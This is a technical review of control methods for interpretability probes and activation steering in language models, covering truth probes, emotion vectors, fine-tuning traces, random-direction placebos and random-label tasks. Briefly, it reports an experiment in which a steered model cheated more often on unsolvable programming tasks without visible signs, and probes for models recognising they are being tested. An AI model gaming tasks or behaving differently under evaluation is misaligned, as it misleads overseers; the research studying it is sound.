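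The remaining test is to run identity pairs through the original output layer of a decoder-only model. This is possible in principle, since Drechsel and Herbold used gradients from the original output layer when they repeated their comparison of many features, including German articles, on a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5. With ordinary sentences, however, the model would often be unsure of the article because it hasn't reached the noun, so the identity gradients would be large again, this time because of missing context rather than a weak head. A fair test needs sentences in which the earlier text already determines the article, for instance by naming the cat before "mit". The researcher would then keep only sentences where the model gives the correct article a high probability, and compare them with sentences where the added head is equally confident.

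## Neutral text in probes of activations: truth, emotion and fine-tuning

Drechsel and Herbold could get a neutral gradient by hiding a word such as "vision" instead of a pronoun, but an activation depends only on the model and the text. A researcher who needs a neutral input for a probe of activations therefore has to find text that lacks the property, and it is often debatable whether a given text does.

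### Statements about places that don't exist

Researchers usually train truth probes only on true and false statements. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labelled "neither". The two places don't exist, so a model can't have learned anything about them.

The researchers invented names by splitting real ones into overlapping groups of two or three letters, counting how often each group follows another, and generating new names with the same frequencies. They then removed any that turned out to exist. Of 500 invented cities, 310 were missing from a geographical database, and a web search found no identical or nearly identical names for 219 of those. They invented drugs, diseases and nouns in much the same way. The three resulting datasets, which cover cities,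 medicines and word definitions, contain 22,655 statements. Of these, 6,252 are "neither", and about half of each kind include the word "not". The researchers tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters.

Their simplest two-class probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and rescales the result by the variation within each class. Its constant term places a score of zero halfway between the two classes' average scores. The researchers added conformal prediction so that the probe could also output "neither". This method uses a separate set of labelled statements to determine which labels are plausible for a given score.

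In this case the method reduces to a simple rule. Define a statement's margin as its score if it is true, and as minus its score if it is false. Let t be the margin that 90% of the labelled statements exceed. The probe then answers

- "true" if the score is above |t|
- "false" if the score is below −|t|
- "neither" if the score lies between −|t| and |t|

The probe labels a statement "neither" when its score falls in a band around zero, and this is the correct label for a statement about an invented city. In Llama-3-8B, the probe separated true from false statements about cities well, but most of the statements that should have been labelled "neither" scored outside the band.

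The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient averaged over the 16 models, where 1 means perfect answers and 0 means guessing. For comparison, the second column shows the score of a hypothetical probe that labels every true and false statement correctly but labels half of the statements that are neither as "true" and the other half as "false".

| Statements | Perfect, but never "neither" | Two-class probe | Three-class probe |
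|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Medicines | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Word definitions | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

On the cities dataset, the two-class probe did about as well as a perfect true-false classifier with no third answer. On the other two datasets it did worse than such a classifier would, so it must also have misclassified some true or false statements.

The rescaling may be part of the cause. It gives the most weight to directions in which real statements hardly vary, and invented names may vary a lot in those directions. If so, this is the same problem with low-variance directions that Emneby and colleagues found in least-squares probes.

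Some positions within a sentence are also neutral. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the words before "Latvia" don't yet make a claim. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scored every token and labeled each statement by its highest score, the two-class probe's average on cities fell from 0.68 to 0.08. For half of the models it was exactly 0, the result of giving every statement the same label. Taking the highest of many neutral scores can easily produce this failure, as the worked example at the start of the report showed for AI agents' text.

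### What the three-class probe learns

The three-class method, called sAwMIL, uses three linear probes, one each for true, false and "neither" statements. Each probe separates its class from everything else. A final step converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Each of the three probes is trained in stages. The first stage fits a classifier to whole sentences, with no label showing which token carries the information. The second marks the highest-scoring tokens as positive examples, but only if they belong to the part of the sentence that completes the claim. The last fits an ordinary linear classifier, using these tokens as positive examples and all the others as negative ones. Because sAwMIL was trained to ignore the early tokens, it did almost equally well with one token or all of them.

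The extra class seems to matter more than the choice of tokens. A simpler three-class probe that read only the last token was nearly as good as sAwMIL when tested on that token, and both were far better than the two-class probes.

However, these probes were trained on "neither" statements, so those statements are a held-out control only for the two-class probes. The researchers also split the training and test data by pairs of names, so an individual name could appear in both. The 219 invented cities appear in 876 statements without "not", an average of four each, so most of the invented cities in the test data probably also appeared in the training data, paired with other countries.

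Tests across datasets show that the probe didn't just memorise names. After training on word definitions, sAwMIL reached 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines, but after training on cities, it reached only 0.63 on word definitions. However, all the invented names come from the same kind of generator, and none of them appeared in a model's training data. The real names are more familiar, particularly in the medical dataset, from which the researchers removed drugs and diseases missing from common text collections. The "neither" probe may therefore detect an unfamiliar name instead of missing knowledge.

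True statements about very obscure real towns would help separate these explanations, because the names are unfamiliar but the truth of the statements is settled. Statements about familiar people and places would also help if their truth was decided only after the model's training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest this second kind of test for future work.

### A midpoint or a class of its own?

"Neither" statements can lie at the midpoint of the true-false axis and still form a separate class. Suppose true statements have activations of (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" statements (0, h). "Neither" statements then score 0 on the true-false axis for any value of h, but if h is large, a third probe can easily distinguish them from the other two classes.

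The risk for a two-class probe grows with h. If its direction is (1, a) instead of (1, 0), true and false statements still score 1 and −1, so the error is undetectable in the training data. But "neither" statements score a·h. If h = 5 and a = 0.2, they all score 1, the same as true statements.

The same example raises doubts about another of the study's conclusions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that sAwMIL's directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and concluded that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically. They measured the pair's effective rank, which is 1 if two directions lie on one line and can be at most 2. It was 1.93. But each direction separates one class from both of the others, so it also has to point away from "neither". If each direction is the difference between one class's average and the average of the other two, the cosine similarity between the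 "true" and "false" directions in the example is

cos = (h² − 9) / (h² + 9)

This is −1 for h = 0, −0.8 for h = 1 and 0 for h = 3, although true and false statements are exact opposites in every case. The study used a different kind of classifier, but the third class should shift its directions similarly. The result is good evidence that "neither" lies off the true-false line, but much weaker evidence that truth and falsehood have separate axes.

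One could also expect a score other than zero. Someone who has never heard of Staakess or Marbate can still reason that a randomly chosen city is probably not in a randomly chosen country. With 200 countries, a random pairing is right about 0.5% of the time, so "Staakess is located in Marbate" is probably false and its negation is probably true. A probe that scored them this way could be detecting a reasonable probability estimate in the model.

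The researchers' definition allows for this. They call a statement false if the model's knowledge gives its negation enough support, and "neither" only if neither the statement nor its negation has enough. A strong guess based on how rarely such pairings are right might count as enough support. When asked directly, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" too often, which is at least consistent with such guessing. Scoring the statements with and without "not" separately would test this better, because opposite shifts could cancel in a joint average.

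Whether "neither" needs its own class depends partly on what the score is for. A single number can measure how strongly the evidence favours one side, and zero is then a reasonable score for a claim about an invented city. But a claim with equally strong evidence on both sides would also score zero. A researcher who wants to know whether the model lacks evidence or has conflicting evidence needs at least one more number.

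A probe that misclassifies neutral statements may still have found a direction that affects the model's answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations along each probe's direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct answer than that of a random answer. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.41 for TTPD's, even though TTPD, a two-class method, did poorly once the test included "neither" statements.

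### Using neutral text to correct a direction

Researchers can also use neutral text to build a probe. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this for 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. To get a vector for an emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all the emotions.

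The researchers noticed that things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores. To reduce this, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and calculated the principal components, which are the directions in which these activations vary most. They took enough components to explain 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

v′ = v − Σ (v · uₖ) uₖ

Here v is the original vector, and each uₖ is a component of length 1. The reasoning is that if texts contain no emotion, any differences between their activations must come from something else.

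The correction reduces the spread of neutral scores. Before it, their variance is

Σ λₖ (v · uₖ)²

where λₖ is the variance along component k and the sum covers all the components. Removing a component from v deletes its term, so the variance on these transcripts can only fall or stay the same. This is true for any vector, including a random one. A smaller spread on the transcripts used for the correction is therefore no evidence that the vector measures emotion.

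The example from the start of the report shows how misleading such a test could be. The learned direction was (0.5, 0.5), where the first number is the weight on the feature and the second the weight on the nuisance. Suppose the neutral texts vary in only one direction, and the researcher removes that direction. In the first row, the texts vary only in the nuisance. In the second, they also vary somewhat in the feature, so they are not quite neutral.

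| Direction in which the neutral texts vary | Corrected direction | Spread on the same texts | Spread on new texts, nuisance only | Score of class A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

(The new texts have nuisance values with a standard deviation of 1.)

The spread on the original texts is zero in both rows, so the two cases can only be distinguished with new texts. The correction worked perfectly in the first row, but in the second it removed nearly all of the feature, and the spread on truly neutral texts is three times as large as class A's score.

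A researcher who wants to use neutral text both to correct the vector and to test the correction can split the text first and use one part for each. The test shows whether the correction holds for more text of the same kind, and a second source of neutral text would show whether it holds more widely. The test should also check the mean, because principal components usually describe variation around the mean, and removing them can leave a constant shift in place.

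### How the emotion vectors did on other text

In the Anthropic study, Sofroniew and colleagues report that the correction smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, but that their main findings also held with the uncorrected vectors.

They tested the vectors on a large collection of documents and conversations that they hadn't used to build them. The passages that scored highest for an emotion did express it. This is a useful check for false positives among the highest scores, but it doesn't show how widely the scores of ordinary text vary around zero.

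Another test used prompts such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only X, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. These prompts are close to identity pairs because they share almost every word. In a similar prompt, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg made no clear difference in the early layers but raised the "terrified" score in later ones. Topic, length and style were all the same, so the vector was responding to what the number meant in context.

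One of the study's other probes shows why unrelated text is worth testing even after good results on held-out examples. The researchers wanted to know whether the model keeps a lasting record of a character's emotion, even when the character is talking about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues with 15 emotions and tested it on dialogues it hadn't seen:

| Type of dialogue | Accuracy |
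|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 71% |
| Emotion hidden | 76% |
| Emotion unexpressed, neutral topic | 39% |
| Emotion unexpressed, writing a story | 76% |
| Emotion unexpressed, discussing other people | 83% |

These results look good against a chance level of about 7%, but on natural documents the scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. The probe would have passed if they had checked only that ordinary text scored near zero.

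It can also be hard to tell which texts are neutral. During a long programming session, the "desperate" score rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. Someone collecting unemotional transcripts might well have included this one. In another experiment, the researchers added the "desperate" vector to the model's activations while it worked on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. It cheated more often, yet an example transcript showed no sign of desperation. The activations may therefore contain a signal that the vector should detect, even when the text has no emotional words. If such transcripts are in the neutral set, the correction can remove part of that signal, as in the second row of the earlier table.

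### Subtracting a model from its fine-tuned version

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, kept the text the same, as in an identity pair, but changed the model. They compared a model with a version that had undergone fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset:

δ = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model

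If both models were the same, δ would be exactly zero for every text. The researchers calculated δ at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. Their main result is the mean δ at each position, because averaging over that many texts shrinks the variation between them to about a hundredth of its size, making even a small constant shift stand out.

They studied 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All had learned something narrow:

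- Twenty had trained on synthetic documents that presented false facts, for example about baking cakes.
- Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also made them behave badly in other areas.
- Six had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it.
- One had trained on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

To interpret the average difference, the researchers used Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a model's activations and records which words the model then predicts. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the model. The words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the model trained on number sequences, and "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice, even though the texts that produced these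 differences were about neither cats nor finance.

The researchers then asked AI agents based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned. Some agents received the Patchscope results and examples of text the model generated with the difference added to its activations. Others could only question the models. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject.

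| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% |
| Conversations only | 50 | 39% |

### When the expectation of zero is wrong

Fine-tuning had changed how the models process unrelated text, and the measurement of that change was sound. A researcher who used this comparison as a control, expecting a result of zero because the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, would have seen the control fail by a large margin.

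Subtracting a model's activations from themselves always gives zero. Expecting zero on unrelated text assumes that fine-tuning affects only texts about its subject. This could easily be false, since training changes parameters that the model uses for all text and so probably causes some difference everywhere. It is more reasonable to expect that the difference on unrelated text contains no information about the training subject, but this also needs to be tested.

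Minder and colleagues think the cause is a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always making words about cakes more likely, even before the text indicates its subject. To test this, they went back to three small models trained on false facts. They replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three. Predictions of ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the shift is overfitting. They became slightly worse in the Gemma model, but replacing the part along unrelated directions had about the same effect, so that result is unclear.

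Comparisons with broader training also support this explanation. Training on one field with more realistic data left weaker traces, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable ones. If the method found a subject in any pair of different models, chat training should have produced strong traces too.

In the most direct test, the researchers mixed 4,000 to 80,000 ordinary web texts into a fixed set of 40,000 training documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the traces considerably. With 40,000 web texts, no group of agents averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, text generated by adding the difference was barely more similar to the fine-tuning documents than ordinary output was, although some relevant words still appeared in the Patchscope results for Qwen3 1.7B.

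Mixing in ordinary texts also weakened what the models learned. In Llama 3.2 1B, only 4,000 ordinary texts brought the traces down to the baseline, but the model also adopted the false facts less strongly. This trade-off was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A trace that fades because the model has learned less is weak evidence about overfitting, so the Qwen and Gemma results are better evidence that the lack of variety in the training data caused the shift.

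## Neutral text and random directions when a model is changed

A probe's score shows what a researcher can read from a model. To test whether the learned direction also affects what the model does, the researcher adds it to the model and looks at the output. With GRADIEND, the researcher adds the decoded update to the model's parameters. With a probe of activations, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to one layer's activations while the model generates text. This is called steering.

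Pushing a model along the learned direction should change nothing on text unrelated to the property, and pushing it the same distance in a random direction should not change the behaviour that the learned direction is supposed to control. Either expectation can fail, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network.

### Choosing an update with neutral text

Drechsel and colleagues changed the parameters of their German models by

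new parameters = old parameters + α · decoded update

where α sets the size of the change. A large α can make "die" more likely simply by damaging the model. The researchers therefore tried a range of values and measured general language performance on their neutral news sentences. For encoder-only models, they counted how often the model predicted the hidden word correctly. For decoder-only models they used perplexity, which rises as the model gives the actual words lower probabilities. They kept the values of α that preserved at least 99% of the original performance. From these they chose the one that gave the new article the highest average probability in the sentences it was meant to change.

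They then compared how much that article's probability changed in article sentences and in the neutral sentences. The table covers seven updates that replace "der" with another article, each tested on three kinds of "der" sentence (masculine nominative, feminine dative and feminine genitive). The effect sizes are Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the probability across sentences.

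| Model | Effect sizes, article sentences | Largest effect size, neutral text | Significant neutral effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 2 of 7 |
| GBERT | 0.04 to 0.71 | 0.03 | 2 of 7 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.09 to 1.17 | 0.17 | 6 of 7 |
| EuroBERT | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.04 to 0.59 | 0.09 | 6 of 7 |
| LLaMA | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.12 | 7 of 7 |

In GermanBERT, all 21 article effects were significant and the neutral effects were tiny. The researchers describe the neutral changes as mostly non-significant, which is true of GermanBERT, GBERT and EuroBERT, but across all six models, 26 of the 42 neutral effects were significant.

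In LLaMA, four of the seven updates had a larger effect size on neutral text than on any of the three kinds of article sentence. The comparison is rough, because the absolute changes were very small and LLaMA's article and neutral probabilities probably came from different output layers. LLaMA's lack of spillover had suggested that larger models memorise less, but it is weak evidence for that if the updates had so little effect specific to articles.

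Effect sizes can understate how much an update changes a model's predictions on neutral text. In GermanBERT, the update for masculine and feminine subjects raised the probability of "die" by 0.04 percentage points in masculine nominative sentences and by 0.05 points in neutral ones, but the effect sizes were 0.30 and 0.01. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 points in the article sentences and several points in the neutral ones. Presumably "die" is almost never a plausible guess before a masculine subject but is sometimes plausible in a news sentence where some other word is hidden. In 9 of GermanBERT's 21 comparisons, the neutral text had the larger raw change. Changes in log-odds would be easier to compare, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% matters more than one from 5% to 5.04%.

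### One neutral set with two jobs

The same neutral sentences helped select each update and then served as evidence that it was specific, which is partly circular. For the decoder-only models, the 99% threshold lets perplexity rise by a factor of at most 1/0.99, so the average log loss can rise by about 0.01. If an update adds δ to an article's probability and takes it proportionally from all other words, the log loss on the correct word rises by about δ. The threshold alone therefore keeps the average neutral shift below roughly 1 percentage point, even if the update is not specific.

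The threshold is looser for encoder-only models, because accuracy changes only when a different word becomes the most probable. An update could raise "die" from 0% to 5% in every neutral sentence without lowering accuracy, as long as the correct word remained the most probable. Two of ModernGBERT's updates passed with a neutral shift of 1.26 points. The comparison with neutral text is therefore still a meaningful test for these models, although choosing α to maximise the article effect while limiting damage on neutral text favours a good result.

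Reporting the article and neutral changes for every α, or testing the updates on another kind of neutral material, would be more useful than splitting the neutral set into one half for choosing α and one for testing. The split would guard against a lucky choice of α, but with 9,570 sentences, luck is probably a minor problem.

The study includes one check of this second kind, a benchmark of 29 German language tasks called SuperGLEBer. Scores for GBERT and GermanGPT-2 barely changed. In EuroBERT, one of the updates from "der" to "die" lowered the score from 68.3 to 67.0, with 95% intervals of ±0.4, although the update's effect size on the neutral sentences was 0.00. Unless repeat runs of the benchmark vary by that much, the update did some damage that did not show up on the neutral sentences. The researchers did not run the benchmark on ModernGBERT and LLaMA, the two models with the largest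 neutral effect sizes, because it required too much computation.

### Overlap far above chance

The overlap between the 1,000 parameters that each probe changes most, described earlier for the four control probes, can also be compared with the overlap between probes that swap the same two articles. The table shows the highest overlap between any two probes in a group, averaged over the six models. (A probe's target cells are the two between which it swaps articles.)

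| Articles swapped | Number of probes | Any shared target cells? | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| der, die | 5 | Yes | 84.0% |
| der, dem | 3 | Yes | 89.9% |
| der, des | 3 | Yes | 82.3% |
| das, die | 2 | No | 75.6% |
| das, dem | 2 | Yes | 76.0% |
| das, des | 2 | Yes | 75.1% |
| dem, des | 2 | No | 80.4% |
| Control: four different pairs | 4 | Yes | 38.9% |

The researchers conclude that swaps of the same two articles rely on shared parameters, even when the gender or case differs. The control supports this, but 38.9% is far above zero. Two random lists of 1,000 from GermanBERT's 109 million parameters would share about 0.009 parameters on average (1,000²/109,000,000), whereas GermanBERT's control probes shared up to 274.

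Part of the reason is that the control probes overlap. They connect four cells in a ring: "die" with "das" in the accusative, "das" with "dem" in the neuter, "dem" with "der" in the dative, and "der" with "die" in the feminine. Each probe shares a target cell, and therefore an article, with each of its two neighbours. Only two of the six possible pairs of probes share no cell or article, and the reported figure is the highest of the six.

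This makes the control stricter than necessary, which strengthens the researchers' case. The "das"/"die" probes and the "dem"/"des" probes share no target cells, and each group has only one pair to choose from, yet their overlaps are about twice the control's.

Shared cells may not account for all of the 38.9%. Some parameters may matter for choosing between any two articles, and others may have large gradients for almost any hidden word. If many parameters are of the second kind, they also inflate the overlap within the article groups. Comparing the German lists with those from a probe for an unrelated property, such as sentiment, would show how common these parameters are.

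### Random directions as a placebo

In a steering experiment, the researcher replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is the learned direction, scaled to length 1. The control uses x + αr instead, where r is a random direction, also of length 1. If both change the output equally, the effect comes from adding a vector of that size, whatever its direction.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the type of the next event in a story a model was writing. One probe predicted "social" events, which change the relations between characters. The researchers added this probe's direction to the activations of OLMo-3.1-32B at every step while it wrote 100 stories, subtracted it for another 100, and used one fixed random direction for a third set. An AI annotator then labelled the events without being told which stories were steered.

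The table shows the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, compared with unsteered stories. Strength is measured in standard deviations of ordinary activations along the probe's direction.

| Strength | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.13 | −24.36 | −6.58 |
| 32 | +26.07 | −32.70 | −7.81 |

Steering in the random direction had an effect clearly different from zero, with 95% intervals of −11.16 to −1.92 and −12.85 to −2.66. Jung and colleagues therefore also compared the steered stories with the randomly steered ones. At strength 16, this comparison changes the measured effects from +17.13 to +23.70 and from −24.36 to −17.78.

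That subtraction assumes that the random direction and the probe's direction disturb the model in the same way. Comparing the results for the two signs of the probe's direction avoids this assumption. Any disturbance that is the same for both signs cancels when we subtract one result from the other, and half the difference is 20.7 points at strength 16 and 29.4 at strength 32. The average of the two results, which estimates the common disturbance, is −3.6 points at strength 16 and −3.3 at strength 32. So the direction had a large effect of its own, and steering in general seems to have made social events somewhat rarer.

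Adding the random direction r lowered the share of social events, but the researchers did not also test subtracting it. If subtracting r had lowered the share too, the cause would be general disturbance, whereas a rise would mean that r happens to point partly away from social events.

In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B at strength 8, adding the direction lowered the share of social events by 11.68 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.88. Most of these stories had degenerated into poor or repetitive text, a sign of general disturbance. A researcher who had only subtracted the direction would have seen the expected drop and might have reported a success. The random direction, at the same length, caused no degeneration in either model. Changes of equal length can therefore disturb a model to very different degrees, so a random direction matched only on length may be too weak a control.

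### When disturbance favours one outcome

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for directions that control which language a model writes in. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts towards Chinese produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering in the other direction lowered the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector lowered it only to 86.6%.

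These are excellent results, but the first placebo test was easy to pass. A disturbed model is unlikely to start writing Chinese by accident, so almost any random vector will score near zero. Moving a model away from Chinese is easier, because switching to English, to another language or to broken text in Latin letters lowers the share of Chinese characters. Srivastav reports that random vectors were not always neutral, particularly when the target was English, and that some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English under random steering.

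The study also found that steering towards English worked in a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it, in all eight comparisons that involved English. In Qwen 3.5-9B, for example, 82.5% of the outputs met the criteria for success when the target was English, compared with 6.6% when it was Chinese. If general disturbance pushes a model towards English, part of this gap is not due to the learned direction. Subtracting the success rate of random vectors for each target language would show how large that part is.

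### Random directions for reading scores

Random directions can also serve as a baseline for what a probe's scores predict. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt presented the situation as real use and the other as a test. In all six models, the probe's best layer separated benchmark questions from ordinary user requests with an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5, which is chance level.

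The same probe did much worse at predicting which outputs would mention being tested. An AI judge rated the outputs, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores. In Olmo3-32B Think, with ratings from 0 to 100, the highest correlation at any layer was about 0.17. The probe's correlations closely tracked those of a random direction from layer to layer, so even this weak correlation may not reflect a real link.

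With ratings from 0 to 3, the probe's highest correlation exceeded the best of ten random directions in only two of the six models (0.188 against 0.134 in Qwen3-32B, and 0.159 against 0.124 in Olmo3-7B). For 1,000 independent prompts, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.03, but the highest value over dozens of layers and ten directions can easily reach 0.1. If the probe were an eleventh random direction, it would come first in a given model with probability 1/11, and in at least two of six models about 10% of the time, so these two results are not much evidence of a link.

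Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models along the probe's direction and compared their ratings with those of the unsteered models. At full strength, the added vector was as long as the average activation, which is a very large change. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but only by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B Think. Disturbing the activations alone is unlikely to make a model talk about being tested in most of its answers, so the Qwen3-8B result is fairly convincing even without a placebo, but the Olmo3-32B Think result would benefit from one.

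### Why one random direction is too few

A small push of size α along a random unit direction r changes the outcome by roughly α(r · g), where g is the gradient of the outcome with respect to the activation. Over many random directions, this change averages zero and has a standard deviation of α‖g‖/√d, where d is the number of entries in the activation. Researchers need this spread to judge whether the learned direction is unusual, and they can't estimate it from a single random direction.

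Collecting more text doesn't show how much the result varies between random directions. The interval from −11.16 to −1.92 in the story experiment describes the uncertainty for only one direction. With 10,000 stories the interval would be much narrower, but another random direction might still give +5. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control.

A simple way to use several is to rank the learned direction's effect among them. If m of N random directions have an effect at least as large, the p-value is

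p = (m + 1) / (N + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random direction, 0.17 with five, 0.048 with 20, and 0.01 with 99. If the researcher chose the layer or strength that gave the learned direction its largest effect, they should choose it the same way for each random direction.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random directions and subtracts their effects from that of the learned direction. It uses the same five for all prompts and answer formats, so a difference between two formats can't come from drawing different random directions. Five are enough to roughly estimate the average disturbance but too few to establish that a direction is exceptional.

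*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) goes further, with 20 directions for each of three kinds of control. Over 109 combinations of settings, the learned directions had an average effect of 0.124 and all three controls averaged close to zero. In one of the comparisons, the learned direction exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls in 72.5% of the settings. The other 27.5% would be easy to overlook in the averages. (With only 20 values, the 97.5th percentile depends almost entirely on the two largest, so the result for any single setting is uncertain.)

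The type of random direction matters as well as the number. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares directions drawn evenly from the whole activation space with directions drawn from the eight along which activations vary most. An evenly drawn direction lies mostly where ordinary activations hardly vary, and a push there may have little effect on the model. Directions from the main eight are a harder test because the model's own activations vary along them. A third type of direction is made by randomly flipping the sign of each training pair's difference before averaging, with the rest of the construction unchanged.

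*How Far Can You Steer?* also addresses the problem seen in Gemma, where directions of equal length did different amounts of damage. One of its controls scales random directions until they change the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral prompts as much as the learned direction does. This scaling succeeded for 94.7% of the attempted controls. A separate outcome then shows whether the learned direction has any effect beyond that of the matched random directions.

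The German study could use the same design. A random update to 109 million parameters would be too weak a control, since it would have almost no component along any relevant gradient. A better control for an update from "der" to "die" would be an update between two other articles, such as "das" and "dem", scaled to cause the same loss of performance on neutral text. If that update raised the probability of "die" in feminine dative sentences about as much as the "der" to "die" update did, the spillover would not be specific to swapping "der" and "die".

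## Random labels and untrained networks

Neutral texts and identity pairs test a finished probe on inputs that should score zero. Other controls test whether the probe could have succeeded even if the model did not represent the property. In these, researchers retrain the probe with random labels or on an untrained copy of the model, and they expect a baseline accuracy rather than a score of zero.

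The simplest random-label control shuffles the labels among the training examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) applies it to probes that sort activations into three classes by the evidence available to the model. With the real labels, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.332, almost exactly the one in three expected from guessing. A much higher figure would have suggested a leak between the training and test data. But every probe should fall to chance on this control, so passing it is little help in determining what the probe detects when the labels are real.

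### A random label for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels that a probe can learn. They studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, roughly matching the frequencies of the real tags. Each word kept its tag across the training and test sentences, so if "dog" received the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" had that tag.

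These tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows their results, in percent, for ELMo's first layer. The multilayer probe has one hidden layer, with 1,000 units in the standard version.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
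|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The standard multilayer probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones. The multilayer probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because a probe that can memorise an arbitrary tag for most words could also memorise each word's usual part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this capacity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a popular way to constrain probes by randomly switching off some of their inputs and hidden units during training, left the selectivity at 4.1.

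The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun, which the linear probe was less able to do.

The highest possible control accuracy depends on how many test words also occur in the training data. If a fraction f of them do, and guessing is right with probability c, the limit is

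f + (1 − f)c

If no test word occurs in training, f is zero and even a probe that memorises perfectly can only guess. A similar problem arises in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), where some probes predict numerical properties of word sequences. The training and test sets share no sequences, so the control probes do worse than always predicting the average. Their R² (the share of variance explained) is negative, which makes the selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. In such cases, high selectivity is not evidence about how much the probe can memorise.

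### The control also depends on the model

Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity in the usual way, to mean that the representation encodes the property. This assumes that accuracy on the random labels measures only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by running the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random parameters.

They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. The table gives accuracies in percent.

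| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

From one network to the other, accuracy on the random tags fell by 24 points for the multilayer probe and by 13 for the linear one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the model's activations, as well as on the probe itself.

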